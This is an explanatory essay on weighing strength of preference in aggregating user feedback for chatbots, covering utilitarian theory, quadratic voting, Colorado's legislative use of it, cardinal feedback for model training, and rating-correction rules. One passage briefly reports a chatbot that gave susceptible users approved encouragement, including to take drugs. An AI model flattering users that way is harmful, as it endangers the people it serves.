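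In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a mathematical argument for adding up people's utilities, the numbers that represent how good each option is for each person. As set out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017), the argument assumes that each person chooses consistently between gambles, and that whoever chooses on society's behalf does too. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank the options by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Anyone who refuses to add up utilities therefore has to reject one of these modest-looking assumptions.

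The proof does not determine the weights, so equal weights need a separate argument. A planner could satisfy Harsanyi's conditions while giving almost no weight to people with "bad taste", or extra weight to people whose preferences are unusual.

With equal weights, the 10,000-user example has a simple break-even point. Let *m* be how much better style X is than style Y for each of the 9,500, and *s* how much better Y is than X for each of the 500. Style Y does more good in total if

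500 × *s* > 9,500 × *m*, or *s* > 19 × *m*

The 500 should therefore prevail on utilitarian grounds only if they care, on average, more than 19 times as much as the other users. This threshold falls as the minority's share of users grows, from 99 for a minority of 1 percent to 9 for 10 percent and 1.5 for 40 percent.

To see whether 19 is a high bar, suppose that style Y is longer and each of the 9,500 spends three extra seconds reading each answer. If everyone receives one answer, that adds up to 28,500 seconds, so style Y would have to save each of the 500 more than 57 seconds to make up for it. It might do so if the short version left them confused and they had to ask again, but probably not if they just preferred style Y's tone.

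The ratings in the example are a very poor guide to whether the minority meets the condition. The 500 gave an average of 6 ratings, and the 9,500 gave an average of 0.01. A developer who adds up these ratings in effect treats each member of the minority as having 600 times as much at stake as each member of the majority. Style Y would win that count even if each member of the minority really had only twice as much at stake.

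### Equal standing, and whether feelings can be compared

Defenders of equal counting can reply that people who must live under the same rules have equal authority over them, and that each person's single vote is meant to express that status, not to measure how much they want something. Someone who finds tax policy boring is still a full citizen when parliament sets the taxes. Dahl himself came to justify majority rule this way. Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019) quotes his later book *On Political Equality*: "Majority rule is justified only as a means of achieving political equality." Equal counting also has a practical advantage, since nobody gains influence by exaggerating.

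Another argument against weighing intensity is that no one can compare the strength of different people's feelings. Many English economists of the 1930s believed that moving money from rich to poor raised total satisfaction, because an extra pound means less to someone who already has many. Lionel Robbins, a British economist, denied that economics could show this. Robbins (1932) explains that two observers who disagree about which of two goods A prefers can ask A, or watch what A chooses. They have no such way to settle whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. A blood test would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and asking won't help if A and B each claim to get more, because neither can look into the other's mind.

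Robbins then imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower one. Robbins's readers could call this hateful, but he thought no evidence could prove the visitor wrong. If a group of chatbot users said they cared 20 times as much as everyone else, their claim would put them just over the threshold of 19, and nobody could check it directly either.

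This doubt applies just as much to the assumption that everyone's feelings are equally strong, though people often take it as an argument for giving everyone one vote. Robbins called that assumption a convention, which he was glad to accept. In 1938 he described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and said that political calculations that do not treat people as equal are mostly "morally revolting", according to Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*. He wanted economists to keep making comparisons but admit that these contain a moral judgement.

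Some economists think he conceded too much. Ng (1997) describes the profession as strongly biased against comparing people's utilities and argues for making such comparisons. Rough comparisons do seem reasonable, since few people would seriously doubt that a kidney stone is worse for one person than a badly formatted list is for another. It is much harder to tell whether one group cares 15 or 25 times as much as another, and in the example that difference decides the outcome. The threshold of 19 is therefore most useful when the ratio is clearly above or below it.

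### The utility monster and a common scale

If the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness, one person with an enormous capacity for happiness could be entitled to everything. Robert Nozick made this objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagined "utility monsters" who always gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism would seem to require sacrificing everyone else to such a monster.

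One way to avoid this is to put everyone's preferences on the same scale before adding them up. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, give each person's worst option a score of 0 and best option a score of 1, with the others in between, and then add the scores. In this invented example, a monster and four ordinary people have to divide some resources:

| Use of the resources | Monster's benefit | Benefit to each of the four | Total | Monster's scaled score | Scaled score for each of the four | Scaled total |
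|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the monster | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared | 600 | 9 | 636 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| None to the monster | 0 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Adding up the raw benefits gives the monster everything, while adding up the scaled scores leads to sharing. This happens because scaling discards information about who has more at stake overall and keeps only how strongly each person feels about one option compared with the rest of that person's own list. The scaled scores would be the same if the monster's 1,000 units were relief from agony and the others' 10 units were a small convenience.

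With two options, even this information disappears, because everyone who has a preference gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other. Relative utilitarianism then becomes an ordinary majority vote, and style X beats style Y by 9,500 to 500 however much the minority cares.

Adding a third option, even one nobody wants, can reverse the result by showing how little the majority minds Y. Suppose style Z is too garbled for anyone to use. The 9,500 give X a score of 1, Y 0.96 and Z 0, because X and Y look almost equally good next to Z. The 500 find X as useless as Z, so they give both 0 and Y 1. X now has 9,500 points, while Y has 9,120 from the majority and 500 from the minority, for a total of 9,620.

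This breaks the economist Kenneth Arrow's condition that a group's choice between two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens relax the condition mainly so that intensity can count. Relaxing it also lets whoever writes the list of options influence the winner. For example, the company could add a fourth style, W, that the majority finds as useless as Z and the minority places twice as far below Y as X is. The minority's score for X would then rise from 0 to 0.5, and X would win by 9,750 to 9,620.

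Börgers and Choo derive the 0-to-1 rule from three principles about a planner who respects unanimous preferences. The first is that how much one person counts relative to another depends only on those two people's preferences. The second is that options everyone regards as equivalent to a gamble between other options don't change anyone's weight. The third is that the planner treats everyone alike. The first principle rules out giving people extra weight for being in an unusual minority, which a defender of permanent minorities might want to do. Börgers and Choo claim only that a planner who follows these principles will end up with this rule, not that planners ought to follow them. Their proof requires more than six times as many options as people.

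### Strong wishes and serious interests

Another reply to Nozick changes how well off the monster is. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell imagines an immortal being in constant torment. Resources that would give a human a week's relief from mild suffering would give this being a year's relief from agony. If nobody owns the resources yet, Chappell finds it plausible that the sufferer should get all of them, even though one individual's interests then outweigh everyone else's. He suggests that Nozick's monster troubles people partly because it is already doing well, and many people think benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, a view called prioritarianism.

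A prioritarian would set a lower threshold for the 500 if they are worse off than the other users. If each benefit to them counts double, for example, they need to care only 9.5 times as much as the others.

Chappell also discusses a case where intuitions may differ. One being has a wellbeing of −220, nine others have −200 each, and there are ten resources to hand out. Each resource relieves 2 points of suffering for the first being or 1 point for any other. Giving them all to the worst-off being relieves 20 points and brings it level with the rest. Giving one to each being relieves only 11, but some may still prefer this because everyone gets something. Chappell would give them all to the worst-off being, and he asks why identical treatment should be fair when needs differ.

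In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) judges people's claims by what they need rather than by how much they want something. He distinguishes subjective standards, which rely only on the preferences of the people affected, from objective standards, which do not. His best-known example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than food, but his claim on other people's help to build it is weaker than the claim he would have if he needed help getting enough to eat.

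This standard, applied to feedback, means asking what users stand to lose, such as their health, money, legal rights or time, before asking how upset they are. A user who sends 40 furious messages about missing emojis has a weaker claim than one who mentions in passing that the chatbot gave the wrong dose for a medicine. The standard also covers people who don't know that anything has gone wrong. In an earlier example, 50,000 users received a subtly wrong answer about a medicine and only 50 complained. The others had no feelings about the error to measure, but their interest in a correct answer was just as serious.

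The difficulty is deciding who judges what is serious. The monument builder may sincerely believe that his god matters more than his food, and an official who overrules him is replacing his values with somebody else's. Scanlon himself thought the reasons for preferring objective standards were inconclusive and possibly circular. People may call an interest urgent because they already believe others ought to help with it, and then its urgency can't explain why others ought to help.

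The essay collection *Preferences* opens with two quotations that express the disagreement. The psychologist and philosopher William James asks why any demand, however slight, should go unsatisfied unless another creature's demand conflicts with it. The political philosopher John Rawls in effect replies that a strong desire does not prove that satisfying it is right, just as a strong conviction does not prove that the conviction is true.

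Strong preferences that people have cultivated make the problem harder for utilitarians. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a man who deliberately acquires a taste for rare eggs and vintage wine and is then unhappy without them. If the aim is to make everyone equally satisfied, he is now entitled to a larger share. A developer who gave more weight to the most attached users would likewise reward people for becoming attached. Companies can cultivate preferences too. If an unusually warm chatbot has made some users dependent on it, their protests at its removal partly result from the company's design.

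It would be a mistake to discount every cultivated preference, though. People cultivate religion, friendships and a love of music, and these may matter more to them than anything they were born wanting. Even when a company has encouraged an unhealthy attachment, ending it suddenly can hurt users. They may have an urgent claim to advance notice and support, but not to keep the product forever.

Weak preferences can also be misleading, because people used to poor service may stop expecting better. Someone whose language a chatbot has always handled badly may use it only for simple tasks and report little dissatisfaction. A developer who measures only intensity would rank this user's problem low, but might rank it much higher after asking what the user is missing.

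### Organising as well as caring

Even if intensity should count, the volume of feedback would measure it poorly, because some groups can act together much more easily than others. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a campaign wins something for a whole group, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, especially in large groups, where each person's share of the benefit is usually small and nobody notices who isn't helping.

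Suppose a change to an AI shopping assistant would earn ten sellers £1,000 each and cost 100,000 shoppers £1 each. A campaign for or against it costs £500. Any one seller would gain by paying for the whole campaign, but no shopper would spend £500 to save £1. The company hears only from the sellers and makes the change, although the shoppers lose £100,000 and the sellers gain only £10,000. Each seller cares 1,000 times as much as each shopper, but shoppers outnumber sellers by 10,000 to one, so that difference is far too small to justify the change.

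Olson argued that large groups usually overcome this problem by offering members something that outsiders don't get, such as a trade union's insurance or legal advice. Once an organisation exists, it can campaign on other matters at little extra cost. Two groups of 500 patients may depend equally on a chatbot's explanations of their illness. If one group already shares an online forum and the members of the other have never met, the first can send hundreds of messages in an afternoon. The company will receive far more feedback from the first group, although both care equally.

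Olson's argument fits petitions and letter-writing better than rating buttons. Clicking takes so little effort that people may rate an answer out of annoyance or gratitude, without considering whether the rating will change anything. Many people also join large campaigns out of conviction, although their own contribution will make no visible difference. Olson's theory doesn't explain this well, but it explains why silence from a large group is weak evidence that its members don't care.

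Who prevails may also depend on what people expect others to do. Ray, Eliaz and Razin (2007) model a group choosing between two options, where members care to different degrees and can declare themselves neutral to avoid disagreement. In one stable outcome, the majority pushes harder and wins through both numbers and effort. If the group is large enough, the same preferences generally also allow a stable outcome in which the minority pushes so much harder that it more than makes up for its small numbers.

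### Three kinds of feedback

People who disagree about how to weigh intensity in general may still agree about particular cases, depending largely on whether the feedback reports a serious harm, expresses a taste, or concerns a contested value that will bind everyone.

A report of serious harm is evidence of what happened, and one true report can be enough to justify action. If a reviewer confirms that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, a utilitarian will want it fixed because the possible injury is large compared with the burden of fixing it. By Scanlon's standard, the problem is urgent. A defender of equal standing can agree, because an equal say over common rules doesn't include a right to expose other users to poisoning. Robbins's doubt matters little here, since nobody has to compare the injury precisely with anyone's inconvenience.

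This agreement may not extend to the remedy. The developer could correct the particular error or stop the chatbot from answering any question about doses. The second remedy might deprive 100,000 other people of useful information, which could harm some of them. The report doesn't settle that trade-off, however serious the original error was.

For matters of taste, the best solution is often to let users choose their own style, so that 9,500 can have X and 500 can have Y. Total satisfaction is higher, as utilitarians want, everyone has the same right to choose, and nobody's urgent interests are harmed. The company still needs a default for people who never open the settings. Counting each person once is a sensible way to choose it, because a mistake does little harm and users can reverse it. The default matters more if the minority would struggle to change it, as some people with disabilities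 might.

Choice is only a partial solution, because some users may like answers that harm them. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot gave susceptible users encouragement they approved of, including encouragement to take drugs. A developer should treat such answers as possibly harmful even if every user who receives them is delighted.

Contested values that bind everyone are the hardest kind. They include how a chatbot should describe a disputed war, or whether it should help people write arguments against abortion. Separate settings won't satisfy people who care about what it tells others, and there may be passionate people on both sides. Equal standing has its strongest claim here, because the decision sets a common rule. Many utilitarians could accept equal counting as a working rule for these cases, since nobody can easily verify how much each side cares and extra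 weight for passion would encourage exaggeration. (Quadratic voting, in which extra votes cost progressively more, tries to reduce that problem.)

Equal counting still needs limits. A majority of users might be happy for a chatbot to repeat false accusations against a small religious group, but the group's interest in safety does not depend on how many people share it. Scanlon's standard can justify ruling out such an option before anyone votes. Some utilitarians would also let a minority prevail on other questions if evidence from outside the ratings showed that it had far more at stake, but strict defenders of equal counting would not.

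People can also disagree about which kind of feedback they are looking at. A parent who asks a school to remove a novel may see it as a danger to children, while other parents see a dispute about values. One useful test is whether somebody who rejects the complainant's values could still confirm the harm. A report of a wrong dose easily passes this test, but offence at a novel usually doesn't. A joke that demeans an ethnic group is harder to classify, because people disagree about its effects and about whether the insult is itself a harm. Treating such jokes as serious harm is then a choice about values that binds everyone, and the number of reports is no better a reason for that choice than for a decision on any other contested question.

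## Asking people how much they care

An extra click takes almost no effort, so the number of ratings is a poor guide to how much people care. People can also exaggerate when developers ask them how much they care, so economists have designed voting rules and surveys in which expressing a strong preference uses up something scarce.

### Why people exaggerate on rating scales

Most surveys measure strength of feeling with a Likert scale, which typically runs from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour". The answers contain some information about intensity. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) found in *Who cares?* that Americans who said they felt strongly about gun control donated more to groups on their side than people who chose a milder answer.

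But people give up nothing by choosing "strongly", so they can choose it for every question. A Democrat with mild views on abortion may report strong support for abortion rights out of party loyalty, which puts them in the same category as someone who would campaign for those rights. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) makes a similar point about score voting, in which people give each option a number of points on a fixed scale. The points are "free", so nothing discourages extreme scores.

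People have a reason to exaggerate how much they care when their answers will decide something. Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019) explains that Democrats in Colorado's legislature wanted to know which bills mattered most to their members, but each member had a reason to call a pet bill by far the most important. Likewise, a chatbot user who wants longer answers does best to rate that change 10 out of 10, even if 6 would be honest. If everyone does this, the ratings show only which side each person is on, and adding them up amounts to an ordinary majority vote.

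### A price that rises with every vote

Quadratic voting discourages people from exaggerating how much they care. Each person has a budget of credits and can buy several votes on the same issue, but *n* votes cost *n*² credits. The economist Glen Weyl proposed this form of the rule in 2012, building on earlier work by others.

| Votes on one issue | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
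|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

Someone who already has *n* votes pays 2*n* + 1 credits for the next one, or roughly 2*n*. Suppose the outcome is worth *v* to this person, one more vote has a chance *p* of changing the result, and a credit is worth *c* if spent on something else. It makes sense to keep buying votes until the expected benefit of another no longer exceeds its cost:

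*p* × *v* = 2*n* × *c*, so *n* = (*p* × *v*) / (2*c*)

If *p* and *c* are the same for everyone, the number of votes is proportional to *v*. A person who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes, so the side with more at stake in total wins.

Other pricing rules don't make votes proportional to how much people care. If every vote cost one credit, a voter who found the first vote on an issue worth buying would also want the next, and would spend the whole budget on the issue they cared about most. If *n* votes cost *n*³ credits, the next vote would cost about 3*n*², and someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes.

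In an invented example, a company lets users vote on three changes to its chatbot: longer explanations, fewer emojis and a warmer tone. Ana has 100 credits, and the changes matter to her in the ratio 8 to 5 to 3. If she thinks a vote is equally likely to change the result on each issue, her best choice is 8 votes for explanations, 5 for emojis and 3 for tone, which costs 64 + 25 + 9 = 98 credits. A ninth vote for explanations would cost 17 more credits, so she would have to give up two emoji votes, which together are worth more to her than the ninth vote.

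Three other users slightly dislike long explanations. Each spends 4 credits on 2 votes against them and uses the rest elsewhere. Longer explanations win by 8 votes to 6, although three of the four users oppose them. With two more such opponents, longer explanations would lose by 10 votes to 8, so the number of people on each side still affects the result.

### What the argument assumes

The formula assumes that every voter has the same chance of swaying the result. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) shows that this is false when voters respond sensibly to one another. In its mathematical model, quadratic voting still comes ever closer to choosing the option with the higher total benefit as the number of voters grows. But *Quadratic Voting with Asymmetric Information about Policy Effects* (Liang, 2020) reports that the rule can fail even in large populations when people's valuations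 depend on one another.

A credit also has to be worth the same to everyone, which is unlikely if people pay with their own money, as in Weyl's original version. If a pound is worth a tenth as much to a rich voter as to a poor one, the rich voter will buy ten times as many votes for the same strength of feeling. Giving everyone an equal budget of artificial credits removes this advantage. But credits then have the same limitation as relative utilitarianism, because someone with a desperate need on all three issues gets the same 100 credits as someone mildly interested in all three.

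A fixed budget also limits how much intensity can count. In the earlier example of 10,000 users, 9,500 mildly preferred style X and 500 strongly preferred style Y. With 100 credits each, the 500 can cast at most 10 votes each, or 5,000 in total. If every member of the majority casts one vote, style Y loses by 9,500 to 5,000, even if each member of the minority has 30 times as much at stake, well above the break-even point of 19. Allowing fractions of a vote would help, because members of the majority could then express preferences too weak to justify a whole vote.

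That calculation assumes that everyone votes. In the original example, 300 members of the minority gave ratings and only 95 members of the majority did. If each of the 300 spends all 100 credits on style Y and each of the 95 buys one vote for style X, style Y wins by 3,000 votes to 95, just as it did when clicks were free. Even if the 95 also spent all their credits, they would have only 950 votes. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) point out in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* that most of the theory assumes everyone votes, but that people choose whether to vote, and their reasons for voting may also affect how many votes they cast.

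Because each extra vote takes more credits than the last, people can also gain votes by supporting each other's changes. Suppose Ben cares only about emojis and Cara only about tone. Alone, each can spend 100 credits to cast 10 votes for the change they want. If they each spend 49 credits on each issue instead, each change gets 14 votes, 7 from each person. False accounts do more damage, because a person who can divide 100 credits among 100 accounts gets 100 votes instead of 10, with each account spending one credit on one vote. If every new account comes with its own 100 credits, ten accounts also give one person 100 votes.

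### Saving votes for what matters

Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, let people save votes for the decisions they care about most. Suppose a central bank's board makes one decision a month and gives each member 12 votes for the year. A member who cares little about the decisions in January and February can save those votes and cast three in March. A minority can then win a decision that matters a great deal to it, but it will have less influence over other decisions.

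The weakness is that a third vote on a decision uses up no more of a member's supply than the first, so a member may be tempted to save every vote for one decision. The votes on that decision then reveal less about how strongly people feel, because someone who cares moderately about one issue and hardly at all about the others will also put every vote on it.

*Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2018) tested both methods with Californians recruited online. Participants considered four proposals then being prepared for the state's 2016 ballot, including one to lengthen the time teachers must work before they get tenure. They said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the proposals to show how much each mattered to them. Both methods let minorities win some votes and produced higher total welfare than majority voting. However, intensity was measured by how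 participants divided their own points, and everyone had the same number, so the experiment can't show whether the winning minorities really had more at stake than the people they defeated.

### Tests against ordinary surveys

Researchers have also used quadratic voting as a survey method, with no decision depending on the result. In *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues asked Americans about ten policies, including gun background checks, the minimum wage and abortion. They randomly assigned people to a seven-point Likert scale, a quadratic survey with 100 credits, or both, with the Likert scale first. Just over 1,000 people completed each version.

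| | Likert scale | Quadratic survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent answering | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of revisions | 1 | 5 |
| Gave strong answers on at least 8 of 10 policies (people who took both) | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Average rating of the experience, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

The limited budget of credits made people choose among issues. One participant gave nearly every policy the strongest possible answer on the Likert scale, but voted only on the minimum wage, taxation and equal pay in the quadratic survey. Some people complained that the limit kept them from expressing how they felt. Others seem to have bought votes on issues they had no opinion about to use up their credits, so a single vote may not reflect any preference.

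At the end, participants could tick the issues on which they wanted information about taking action. Among strong supporters of a policy, about 42 percent did so with the Likert scale and 43 percent with the quadratic survey. But the quadratic survey could also divide these supporters by how many votes they had bought, and those who had bought more were more likely to want the information. This is only modest evidence that the votes measured intensity, because ticking a box takes hardly any effort.

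*I Can Show What I Really Like* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared survey answers with choices about money. In one of its two online experiments, people answered either a Likert or a quadratic survey about which social causes deserved government spending. They then said how much of a possible $35 lottery prize they would give to a charity for each cause. Quadratic answers matched the donations better than Likert answers did, with a medium to large effect, provided that people had enough credits. The other experiment, on what people value when watching a video, gave a similar result.

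Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022) describes the team's preliminary follow-up, in which the advantage over the Likert scale disappeared if votes had a constant price or people had no budget limit. It concludes that both the rising price and the limit are necessary. The evidence is thin, because failing to find a clear difference doesn't prove that there was none.

Cavaillé and her colleagues ran the most demanding of these tests, with 3,551 people from a panel designed to represent the US population. They compared the quadratic survey with a Likert scale, both alone and followed by a question about how important the issue was to the person. Participants could then promise part of a possible $100 prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Quadratic answers predicted these donations clearly better than Likert answers. Adding the importance question to the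 Likert scale did not improve predictions by a statistically clear margin on any of the six measures of behaviour.

Four months later, some participants could write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. The quadratic survey again seemed to do better, but the smaller sample made the comparison imprecise. The quadratic survey also had a higher dropout rate, at 6 percent compared with 1 percent for the other methods. In Quarfoot and colleagues' study, though, completion rates were nearly the same.

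Dividing a prize between charities resembles dividing credits between issues, so these tests may favour the quadratic survey. The letters are a useful check because they took effort instead of money. None of the tests solves the problem of comparing how much different people care. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that two people who each spend 9 credits on a policy may not care about it equally.

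### Colorado's experiment

In 2018 each Democrat in the Colorado House had 15 votes to cast for 15 bills. This produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals, according to The Colorado Sun (2019). The following year, lawmakers had about $40 million for more than 100 bills that would cost over $120 million in total, and Hansen organised a quadratic vote. Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that 41 lawmakers each had 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills, and that nobody spent all 100 on one bill. A bill on equal pay for women won by a wide margin.

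Hansen said the vote gave "a better signal with less noise". RadicalxChange, which promotes quadratic voting and helped run the polls, reports in *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* that the polls gave clear priorities for five years. But clearer gaps between bills don't necessarily make a list more accurate, and nobody compared the results with an independent measure of what lawmakers wanted. Hansen thought many of the bills would have received money under any procedure. The state Senate ranked its bills in 2019, and one of its leaders found that more straightforward.

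The vote was only advisory, and party leaders funded some bills that ranked low. Two of the session's most important proposals, including one to legalise sports betting, got relatively few votes. Hansen believed that his colleagues had saved their tokens because they knew the proposals would go ahead anyway. In the formula, *v* was high but *p* was close to zero. Chatbot users might likewise use no tokens to correct dangerous medical advice if they assumed that the company would fix it anyway.

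The lawmakers voted anonymously, which Hansen thought helped them be honest. In January 2024 a judge ruled that the secrecy broke Colorado's open meetings law, because citizens could not see how their representatives had voted. The Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) called quadratic voting itself lawful and useful if done openly. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) reported that in April the Democrats instead used a Google survey, in which members picked their top bills in three categories, and published everyone's choices.

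### Teaching a model how much better an answer is

Most comparisons used in AI training are ordinal, meaning they record which answer a person prefers but not by how much. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that developers need cardinal feedback, which also records the size of the difference. In their example, model A avoids a critical medical error, an improvement of 100 units, while model B answers two other questions slightly better, an improvement of 0.2 units on each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons even though model A does far more good.

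They prove that no training method can reliably solve this problem from ordinal comparisons alone. A simple case shows why:

1. Two models differ in only two answers. The first handles a medical question better, and the second writes a better poem.
2. Two developers agree about which answer is better in each case. One cares more about medicine and prefers the first model overall, while the other cares more about poetry and prefers the second.
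3. Both developers record the same comparisons, so a training method that sees only those comparisons must choose the same model for both.
4. One of them therefore gets the wrong model, and collecting more comparisons of this kind won't help.

The Bradley–Terry formula infers the size of a difference between two answers from how often people choose each one, but this doesn't solve the problem. It treats removing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice as about equally large improvements, because nearly everyone will prefer the corrected answer in both cases. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair of answers, so they don't show how often people would choose each one.

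The proof concerns a single developer's priorities. Halpern and colleagues showed that comparisons can hide how much different people have at stake. Whitfill and Slocum show that comparisons can also hide how much is at stake in different questions, even for one person.

To collect cardinal feedback, Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators and asked for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The annotators gave more than 25,000 of these judgements and reported that each took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than an ordinary comparison. One annotator put a high value (6.34) on replacing an error code with a proper explanation of data structures. A slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" received a low value (0.13). Whitfill and Slocum rescaled each annotator's amounts so that someone who habitually named large sums would not count for more. This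 reduces the influence of wealth, but it would also hide that one person had more at stake overall.

In a first test, annotators chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts picked the model they preferred in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on ordinary comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, in both ways and tested it on new examples:

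| | Trained on which answer is better | Trained on how much better |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, counting each case by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the answers differed mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where they differed mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

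The second model did better on important cases and worse on matters of style, the trade-off Whitfill and Slocum wanted. But the size of the gain is uncertain. In the first row, one alternative value of a training setting changed the results to 50 and 65 percent, and another changed them to 34 percent for both models. The experiment supports collecting this kind of feedback, but five annotators and one small model are not enough to show how much a leading lab would gain from it.

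The annotators also didn't have to pay the amounts they stated. This may matter little for hired annotators, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate and whose bonuses depended on agreeing with one another. But a user who wants a company to bring back a favourite model could claim to be willing to pay £1,000 for every answer in the old style. A company that wanted such amounts from its users would have to make each claim use up a limited resource, for example by giving each person a small monthly allowance of credits to attach to ratings.

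## Rules that limit the pull of the most active

Most feedback arrives as free clicks, without a budget of credits behind it, but a developer can still choose how to count the clicks. In the example of 10,000 users, 95 of the 9,500 who mildly prefer style X rate one answer each, and 300 of the 500 who strongly prefer style Y rate ten each. The winner depends on the aggregation rule:

| Rule | Style X | Style Y | Share for Y |
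|---|---|---|---|
| Count every rating | 95 | 3,000 | 97% |
| Count each rater once | 95 | 300 | 76% |
| Count the square root of each person's ratings | 95 | 949 | 91% |
| Reweight raters by their group's response rate | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |

### One rating per person

A per-person cap limits how much one person's feedback can add to the total. With a cap of one rating per person, the 3,000 ratings for style Y shrink to 300. Style Y still wins by about three to one, because the 9,405 members of the majority who rated nothing still aren't counted.

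There is a good statistical reason to want many people rather than many ratings from each. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analysed how accurately ratings from a sample of people represent all users. Part of the uncertainty comes from variation within one person's ratings, and part comes from differences between people. In simplified form, if *m* people give *n* ratings each, the uncertainty of the average (its variance) is

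(variation between people + variation within a person / *n*) / *m*

Suppose both kinds of variation equal 1 and the developer can collect 1,000 ratings. One rating from each of 1,000 people gives an uncertainty of 0.002. Ten ratings from each of 100 people give 0.011, and 100 ratings from each of ten people give 0.101. Even unlimited ratings from those ten people would only reduce it to 0.1. Barreto and colleagues conclude that one rating per person is the best use of a fixed budget. But they assume that the developer draws people at random from all users, which isn't the case when people volunteer.

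A cap can also throw away useful reports. A limit of one complaint per person would have kept only one of the 2,400 that Marcie Lipsitt filed about inaccessible websites. Counting each person once per issue makes more sense, because someone who finds 50 separate faults can then report them all. The developer then has to decide which complaints concern the same fault and record which account sent each one, though someone who opens ten accounts will still be counted ten times.

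### The square root

Under a square-root rule, a person who gives *n* ratings counts as √*n*. Each of the 300 frequent raters counts as about 3.16, and together they count as about 949. On Facebook, the rule would have given a user with 1,500 interactions 10 times as much influence as a user with 15, instead of 100 times.

A developer might choose this rule as a compromise if they think each additional rating carries some information about intensity, but less than the one before. It uses the same square-root curve as quadratic voting, in which 100 credits buy ten votes. However, the case for quadratic voting depends on credits being scarce, and clicks aren't scarce. In the example, the rule gives the minority a larger lead than a cap does, which is an improvement only if the frequent raters have more at stake.

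Like quadratic voting, the rule also rewards people for splitting their activity between accounts. A plain count doesn't, because splitting leaves the total unchanged.

### Making up for those who don't respond

Reweighting weights each response in inverse proportion to the chance that someone in the rater's group responds. One percent of the majority rated an answer, so its 95 raters count as 95 / 0.01 = 9,500 people. Sixty percent of the minority rated one, so its 300 raters count as 300 / 0.6 = 500. This recovers breadth exactly but removes intensity, so style Y would lose no matter how much the minority had at stake.

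The calculation requires separate response rates for people who prefer X and people who prefer Y, but the developer doesn't know what the silent users prefer. It knows only that 395 of 10,000 users, or 3.95 percent, gave ratings. Applying that rate to everyone gives 2,405 for X and 7,595 for Y, the same proportions that a cap produces. To do better, the developer has to divide users by something it can observe, such as their language or the subject of their questions, and hope that this separates people who prefer X from people who prefer Y.

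Large weights also magnify the effect of chance. If five more members of the majority had happened to rate an answer, the estimate for X would have risen by 500, as much as the whole minority. If a group never responds, no weight can recover its views.

The dependence on outside knowledge is just as strong when a developer wants to know how many answers satisfied people. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a language model in commercial use whose raw feedback implied that 34 percent of its answers were good. A correction for selection raised the figure to 83 percent. Simple arithmetic shows how far the result depends on one assumption:

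| How much likelier dissatisfied users are to rate | Satisfaction rate that would produce 34% positive ratings |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 34% |
| 3 times | 61% |
| 9.5 times | 83% |
| 30 times | 94% |

The ratings fit every row equally well. Morandi and Viswanathan ran into this problem when they simulated sparse feedback on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. With little prior information about response rates, their statistical models missed the true quality by 22 to 33 percentage points. With rough information, the best model was off by 4 to 13 points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw average.

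A high number of thumbs-down may mean that many users are dissatisfied or that the dissatisfied ones are keen to rate. The claim that operators can tell which from any feedback channel therefore seems too optimistic. Asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied would distinguish the two.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem with signals such as copying an answer. People may copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a pleasant conversation. Meta's team had treated every answer without a heart as a negative example. Wang and colleagues instead estimate how likely it is that the user liked each answer and how likely it is that the user was inclined to act, and they treat an uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked.

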